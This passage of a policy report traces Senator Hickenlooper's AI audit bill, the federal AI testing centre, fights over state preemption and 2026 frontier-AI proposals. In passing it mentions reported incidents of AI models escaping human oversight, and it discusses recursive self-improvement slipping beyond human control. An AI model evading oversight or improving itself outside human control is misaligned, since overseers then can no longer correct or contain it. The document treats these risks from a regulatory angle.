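The two sponsors described the bill differently. Senator Hickenlooper's office announced in July 2024 that auditors "would verify risk management claims of AI companies" and compliance with AI guardrails. In the same release, Senator Capito stressed "a voluntary set of guidelines", and her office used nearly the same words in 2025. Her description is closer to the bill's text. Hickenlooper's makes more sense as a plan for later, because his office also wrote that independent checks would become more important as Congress moved to establish AI regulations. Auditors would already have methods by the time there were rules to audit against.

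This ambiguity probably helped the bill win supporters, since people who disagreed about regulation could all back it. Josh Landau of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, praised it as flexible and voluntary. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, which wanted mandatory audits, said that outsiders could not tell whether a company's evaluation was complete, accurate and honest, and that the bill would solve this. That overstates the bill's effect, because an outsider who never sees Aspenline's report gains nothing from the standards behind it. Dan Correa of the Federation of American Scientists argued more modestly that the bill would give developers and evaluators some certainty while the country worked out how to regulate AI.

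Some supporters also had a professional interest in the bill. The Institute of Internal Auditors, whose members would be natural candidates for internal assurance work, said it had given Hickenlooper's staff language that went into the bill. That is relevant context for the bill's favorable treatment of in-house evaluation, though such contributions are a normal part of writing legislation and don't make the language bad.

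Axios judged that the bill's light touch would appeal to Republicans but that the work would further strain an "already-strapped agency". S. 2615 authorises no money for that work, although in Boulder Hickenlooper had called on Congress to fund NIST's work on standards. Correa had also asked for NIST to have enough resources.

Ted Cruz objected to the AI bills that the committee approved in July 2024 as a group. According to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2024), he saw regulatory overreach in them and said he would oppose them on the floor unless the sponsors amended them. That is an odd objection to the VET AI Act, which places no obligations on companies. It would be more plausible as a prediction that the act will lead to regulation, since legislators and courts sometimes turn voluntary standards into requirements. His view matters more now because he has chaired the Commerce Committee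 since January 2025 and has a large say in which bills get a vote.

### The bill with duties

An earlier bill contained the obligations missing from the VET AI Act. John Thune introduced the AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act in November 2023, and the U.S. Senate's *S. 3312* (2024) lists Hickenlooper and Capito as co-sponsors. As introduced, it would have required large internet platforms to tell users when showing them AI-generated content. Organisations deploying "high-impact" systems, such as those that affect access to housing, jobs or credit, would have had to send transparency reports to the Commerce Department. For a smaller group of "critical-impact" systems, companies would have had to certify that they met the department's testing standards, with civil penalties for violations.

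Thune's bill relied on self-certification, much like the scheme Espinel had recommended to Hickenlooper's subcommittee two months earlier. It imposed duties but didn't provide for outside auditors, whom Hickenlooper's later bill included without imposing any duties. Together, the bills could have created something close to the system he described in Boulder if Congress had required the auditors to check the certifications, but neither bill included that requirement.

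The committee replaced the entire text of Thune's bill and approved it on the same day as the VET AI Act. Thune said he wanted basic rules that would protect consumers and limit government intervention (Senator Thune's office, *Thune Applauds Passage of Bipartisan AI Bill in Senate Commerce Committee*, 2024). His bill also died at the end of that Congress.

### The AI Safety Institute

Hickenlooper also sought to establish NIST's own testing body in law. The executive branch had created the AI Safety Institute, so a new administration could reshape or close it without Congress's approval. On 18 April 2024 Cantwell, Young, Marsha Blackburn and Hickenlooper introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act to authorise the institute. According to *Hickenlooper, Bipartisan Senators Introduce AI Bill to Accelerate Innovation, Strengthen U.S. Leadership* (2024), from Senator Hickenlooper's office, the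 institute would develop AI standards, and the bill would also create public-private test facilities and an international coalition on standards.

Cruz tried to remove the institute from the bill in committee, according to DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate*. MeriTalk quoted him calling it "a radical AI Safety Institute". His attempt failed, and the committee approved the bill by voice vote, but the bill went no further in that Congress.

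The new administration then reshaped the institute, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. NIST (2025) described it as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and collaborative research. Writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that had supported the VET AI Act, MacKenzie said in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the core mission was continuing under a new name.

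In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The body was then renamed again and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

An Associated Press investigation, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), found that the centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The administration hired and fired one director within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been filling in since. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

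Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in October that three senior officials would move there. Critics fear the White House could soften findings to please the industry, while others think the attention might bring more money. Both could be right, but a testing body that answers to the White House and keeps its results private is a poor substitute for the independent check Hickenlooper wanted.

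The centre still does useful technical work. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on its draft guidance for measuring "uplift", which is how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do a task. The centre has also published practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. NIST would do similar work under the VET AI Act, but this work is going ahead without the bill.

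The four senators reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act in February 2026, this time to authorise CAISI. The announcement from Hickenlooper's office, *Hickenlooper, Bipartisan Senators Reintroduce Bill to Accelerate AI Innovation, Strengthen U.S. Leadership* (2026), reused his 2024 statement, which praised the AI Safety Institute by its old name. The bill had not become law by December 2026. A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, has got further, and the House Science Committee voted 29–0 for it in June 2026. It would give the centre new tasks, including tracking how far AI systems can do AI research by themselves. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed an amendment authorising $100 million for the centre but withdrew it.

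A law would make the centre harder to abolish, but not necessarily more open. Under the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), the centre would assess AI systems using public information or whatever companies chose to provide, and NIST would gain no new enforcement power. Unlike the VET AI Act, the bill names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats among the centre's subjects. But each company would decide which of its material was confidential, and only the centre and that company could then see it. NIST could publish combined results with the names removed. The section establishing the centre would not require it to publish its findings about a particular model, so the centre could have stopped issuing its reports even if the bill had passed in February.

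## State preemption and the turn to frontier AI safety, 2025–2026

Two months before Hickenlooper introduced his bill for voluntary guidelines, his home state of Colorado enacted an AI law with penalties. Congress argued for much of 2025 and 2026 over whether states could keep such laws, and Hickenlooper played only a small part in that debate. He wanted national standards but said little about how they should affect state ones. He was much bolder about frontier AI by November 2026, when he suggested that Congress consider banning one kind of AI development.

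### Colorado's law and what preemption would do to it

Colorado's 2024 act was the country's first comprehensive state AI law, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026). It covered "high-risk" systems used in decisions about jobs, housing, health care, insurance, education and financial services. Companies using them would have had to run a risk management programme, assess the systems' impact every year, make disclosures to consumers and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. People could also correct their data and appeal a bad decision, as KUNC's *As Colorado wrestles with how to regulate AI in business decisions* explains. Only the state attorney general could enforce the law.

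This was close to the scheme that Victoria Espinel had recommended to Hickenlooper's subcommittee in 2023. A company could do the annual assessment itself or hire a contractor, who did not have to be independent. The law did give NIST's voluntary framework some legal force, because a company that followed the framework and fixed its own violations could use that as a defence.

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. Congress can set a minimum standard that states may add to (a "floor") or a standard that states may not exceed (a "ceiling"). It can also bar states from regulating something even if there is no federal regulation of it. These approaches have very different effects on a state that has already regulated.

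On 22 May 2025, the House of Representatives passed its version of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a package of tax and spending cuts that would also have barred states from regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. If a Denver bank used AI to reject a loan application, Colorado's law would have required the bank to tell the applicant about the AI and offer an appeal. Under the House ban, the state could not have enforced either duty, and no federal law would have replaced them. Ordinary laws against discrimination in lending would probably still have applied, but the applicant might never have learned that AI had made the decision.

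### Hickenlooper, Polis and Weiser

Hickenlooper's office predicted that the Senate would strip the ban from the bill. Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority, and the Senate's Byrd Rule limits such bills to budgetary matters. His office considered the ban a fairly clear-cut case of setting policy and also mentioned the risk of court battles, according to a Colorado Public Radio story carried by KUNC. The prediction did not address whether a ban would be a good idea if Congress passed it another way.

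Hickenlooper said in his own statement that it was "well past time for Congress to work together and set national standards for AI", and that the standards should protect consumers. He did not say whether states should be free to set stricter rules. Companies hoping to escape Colorado's law and consumer groups hoping to extend it to the other 49 states could both have agreed with him.

He also stayed out of the dispute over Colorado's AI law. In May 2025 several Colorado Democrats, including Polis, Senator Michael Bennet and Representatives Joe Neguse and Brittany Pettersen, signed a letter asking state legislators to postpone the law, which was due to take effect in February 2026. Hickenlooper declined to sign. His office said he knew as a former governor that it can be unhelpful when federal politicians get involved in state issues. This explanation was not an endorsement of the law or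 its start date.

Polis wanted a delay in Colorado and a federal moratorium on state AI laws, preferably one shorter than ten years. His spokeswoman said that preempting the states for several years would give Congress time to create "a true 50-state solution". The argument has some force, since AI products cross state lines and a small company may struggle to follow dozens of different laws. But it depends on Congress using the time, and Congress had let even Hickenlooper's voluntary audit bill die five months earlier.

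Phil Weiser, the attorney general, also favoured delaying Colorado's law but opposed the ban. He and 39 other state attorneys general told Congress that it would be "a huge mistake" to stop states from acting just as people were beginning to understand AI's benefits and harms. In his own letter, *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE*, Weiser urged Congress to write a thoughtful framework instead of a blanket moratorium. He recalled saying in 2019 that the best answer on privacy would be a comprehensive federal law that state attorneys general could help enforce. Hickenlooper had proposed much the same arrangement for privacy in his Boulder speech, so his views may be closer to Weiser's than to Polis's, though he has not explicitly applied the idea to AI safety.

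The Senate removed the ban, as Hickenlooper's office had expected, but by a floor vote rather than under the Byrd Rule. Republicans had rewritten the ban as a condition on federal broadband money, and the Senate parliamentarian, who rules on Byrd Rule questions, let a version go forward. Marsha Blackburn, who had been the senior Republican on Hickenlooper's subcommittee, then offered an amendment to strike it. The Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025. Hickenlooper voted for it, and Thom Tillis cast the only vote against it.

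### From the executive order to the Senate draft

President Trump tried another route in December 2025, issuing an executive order against state AI laws that named Colorado's as an example of one that went too far. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this one relied on threats to sue states and withhold federal money. Axios' *Colorado bucks Trump's AI order* reported that the state's leaders were committed to fixing the law themselves. Polis still wanted a national framework but was encouraged by work on a new state bill, while Weiser threatened to sue the administration.

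Colorado legislators had by then moved the law's start date to 30 June 2026. On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the law, and the Justice Department intervened. On 14 May Colorado repealed it and replaced it with SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. LawFuel also reports a federal court injunction against the original law. Because the country's first comprehensive state AI law never took effect, there is no evidence of whether its yearly assessments would have caught any problems.

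Hickenlooper does not appear to have taken a public position on the executive order, the lawsuit or the replacement law. For the Colorado legislation, at least, that fits what his office said in 2025 about leaving state issues to the state.

Preemption returned in September 2026 as part of a much tougher package. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters account of a draft by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. The draft would override state AI laws and impose a duty of care on developers of the most capable models, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court.

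This was a more serious offer than the 2025 ban, because states would get something in return for giving up their laws. Its value would depend on the wording, which the negotiators had not published. If the federal duties covered only catastrophic risks but the preemption covered all AI laws, the Denver loan applicant would lose the state's protection without getting a federal replacement.

Other groups wanted federal rules to set a floor that states could build on. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, Common Sense Media and others in asking Senate leaders for this in a letter on 16 September. They also asked for safety standards set by government rather than companies, and for audits that were "both mandatory and conducted independently". ARI had supported the VET AI Act in 2024, but by 2026 it and its allies were arguing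 that voluntary commitments go only as far as companies allow, and they cited that summer's incidents of AI models escaping human oversight.

Hickenlooper was not one of the three senators leading the talks, and he does not seem to have said whether he would accept preemption in exchange for a duty of care. This is probably the most important open question about his position, since any strong federal AI bill will have to address state laws.

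### Nuclear weapons, aeroplanes and self-improving AI

Hickenlooper won a second term on 3 November 2026, in an election that also gave Democrats control of the Senate. Speaking by video link to a business conference in Detroit on 16 November, he said that the country regulates nuclear weapons and has rules an aeroplane must meet before it enters service, and that Congress should look for similar fundamental safeguards for AI (Gioino, 2026, *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*).

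Both comparisons involve much stricter controls than a financial audit. A company that gets a bad report from its accountant can usually stay in business. An airliner cannot carry passengers until the Federal Aviation Administration has certified its design, and private companies may not sell nuclear weapons at all. Even though certification is compulsory, the agency delegates much of the checking to manufacturers' own employees. It did so with the Boeing 737 MAX, and two of those aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

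Hickenlooper also raised recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable AI systems, which then do the same. "Maybe we don't need recursive learning, unlimited," he said. He worried about machines reinventing themselves outside their intended domain. AI companies were already using their models to speed up their research. More than 20 researchers, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, had warned in September that automating that research could set off an "intelligence explosion".

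Hickenlooper said it was good that AI companies were "pushing as fast as they can", because American frontier AI should be the best in the world. He was not asking them to slow down in general.

These two wishes conflict if self-improvement is the fastest way to build better AI. A ban on American companies alone might then give China the lead, while a ban covering both countries would need some way for each to check on the other. Reagan had this problem in mind when he said "trust, but verify", and his 1987 missile treaty with the Soviet Union gave each side the right to inspect the other's sites. Hickenlooper has not said whether he would seek such an agreement on AI. The conflict is smaller if he objects only to "unlimited" self-improvement and would allow AI-assisted research under human control.

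Three days later, Hickenlooper put a firmer version in a letter to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, as Democrats prepared to choose the next majority leader (Sen. Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He wrote that the Senate was acting too slowly and that the next leader should have a "day-one plan for responsible regulation". He wanted policies that would support "a robust third-party evaluation ecosystem", reduce national security dangers such as cyber and biological risks, and set clear rules to hold AI companies accountable. He also asked them to examine how to promote competition and open-source innovation, and to consider a ban on recursive self-improvement and a Select Committee on AI.

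His language had changed a good deal since 2023, when he opened his hearing by talking about consumer trust and "reasonable rules of the road". The letter mentions war, blackouts, acts of terror and consequences "both profound and irreversible". He had raised some of these concerns before, in a 2023 letter to the White House about AI and hacking and in Boulder, where he cited the prospect of artificial general intelligence as a reason to act. But no legislation he had introduced would have prohibited a method of building AI.

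The request for outside evaluation changed least. To "support" an ecosystem could mean requiring developers to use it, or equally paying for training and publishing NIST guidelines. The letter does not say that evaluations should be compulsory, who should pay for them or what should happen when a model fails, and it does not mention state laws. These omissions may be reasonable in a one-page letter to colleagues, but they leave his firmest demand for AI safety so far compatible with voluntary audits.

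He followed it on 24 November with a video calling on Congress to pass guardrails. "We should be building AI to expand human potential, not make humans obsolete," he said in the accompanying release, carried by Targeted News Service.

### What a ban would ask of evaluators

In his letter, Hickenlooper describes the purpose of a ban as preventing AI systems "from autonomously advancing beyond our ability to control them". A law would need a more precise definition of what it prohibits. A ban on any use of AI in AI research would outlaw the coding assistants that the companies' engineers use every day, while a ban only on research with no human involvement would let a company comply by having an employee click "approve" on each experiment.

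A workable rule would probably fall between these, perhaps by requiring people to understand and authorise each major training run. Someone would then have to verify that they did, using research logs, computing records and interviews with staff. This would have to happen early, because self-improvement takes place inside the laboratory, possibly months before a product exists, and an audit just before release could come too late.

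The ban and the evaluation ecosystem, which Hickenlooper lists separately, depend on each other. Without evaluators, a ban would rely on the companies' word that they were complying, and evaluators could not enforce it if companies could refuse to admit them.

### The Select Committee

Other Democrats had proposed a committee first. In September, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan Senate Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, saying that Congress needed a dedicated institution to keep pace with the technology (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Ruben Gallego of Arizona also urged Senate leaders to create one. His office said the committee would hold hearings on national security, respond to AI's effects on workers, assess risks to children, elections and critical infrastructure, and study AI's demand for energy.

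Hickenlooper pitched his version in more partisan terms. He wrote that the committee would keep constant attention on AI while "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust to act in their best interests". That is unsurprising in a message to fellow Democrats about their own leadership, but it would be an awkward way to recruit Republicans. His audit bill has had Republican sponsors since he introduced it.

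The Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reported on 20 November that Senate Democrats were debating how to establish guardrails quickly in the next Congress. The argument for a select committee is that AI falls under several existing committees. Commerce oversees NIST, Judiciary handles liability, and Armed Services and Intelligence deal with military uses and spying. A select committee could hire technical staff once and share what they learned, which would help with the shortage of expertise that Todd Young complained about in 2023.

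The argument against Hickenlooper's select committee is that it would take time to set up. The Senate would have to pass a resolution setting the committee's powers, then appoint members and hire staff, while existing committees already have bills to work on. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Commerce, had released her own principles in October, which include a federal role in testing AI. Some select committees can only investigate and report. Hickenlooper wants his to "complement" the other committees, which suggests that Commerce would still handle the bills.

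The history of the VET AI Act slightly favours the sceptics. The Commerce Committee approved it quickly in 2024, but it never reached a vote of the full Senate, so another committee would not have helped. Hickenlooper was at least writing to the right people, since a majority leader largely controls the Senate's schedule and could have helped.

The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* proposes a joint committee of both houses to deal with automated AI research. The committee would avoid two separate investigations and focus on the issue behind Hickenlooper's possible ban, but the House and Senate would first have to agree to create it.

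### Evaluation that a company cannot refuse

By December 2026, the main proposals in Congress went much further than Hickenlooper's bill. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compares three of them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. Unlike the September draft, none would preempt stronger state laws.

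The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, is the least strict of these bills on standards because it would set no binding federal ones. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff of California, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others.

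States have mostly relied on disclosure. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing its catastrophic risks, but they can comply by reporting that none were. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, takes a broadly similar approach.

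| Law or proposal | Who evaluates | Is it compulsory? | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| VET AI Act | An outside evaluator or the company's own staff | No | Nothing under the bill |
| Colorado's 2024 law, now replaced | The company or its contractor | Yes, every year | The attorney general could act against violations |
| California's SB 53 | The developer, with outsiders if it chooses | Disclosure is, outside evaluation is not | Fines of up to $1 million for breaking the law's requirements |
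| Senate draft, September 2026 | Still in dispute | A duty of care would be | The government could block the model, subject to court challenge |
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations under a new Commerce regulator | No binding federal safety standards | The government could block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Evaluations under a new Commerce regulator | Yes, with approval before release | The developer could not release the model |
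| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Yes | The government could block the model, and the developer could be liable for harm |

"Failure" means something different under California's law than under the three congressional proposals. California can fine a developer for hiding an incident or ignoring its own framework, but honestly reporting a worrying test result does not break the law. Under the congressional proposals, the result itself could keep a model off the market.

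The federal proposals also give much of the work to the government, while Hickenlooper has always talked about third parties. Klobuchar said any deal must require developers to work with government experts to verify and test models, and Stan describes control of the tests as the main fight in the Senate talks. Government evaluators do not need a company to hire them again, and they can use classified information about biological or nuclear weapons. But they need money and protection from political pressure, and the federal testing centre has had little of either. Congress could combine the two approaches by letting a regulator order the tests and choose private evaluators to run some of them. That would broadly fit Hickenlooper's letter, but his bill includes no regulator that could order the tests.

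The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what a ban on recursive self-improvement would need. Its evaluators would be inside the company before a model was ready for release, and the government could require limits on how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would start 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in early 2027, a senator who wants a plan on day one would have to wait until the second half of 2028 for them to begin.
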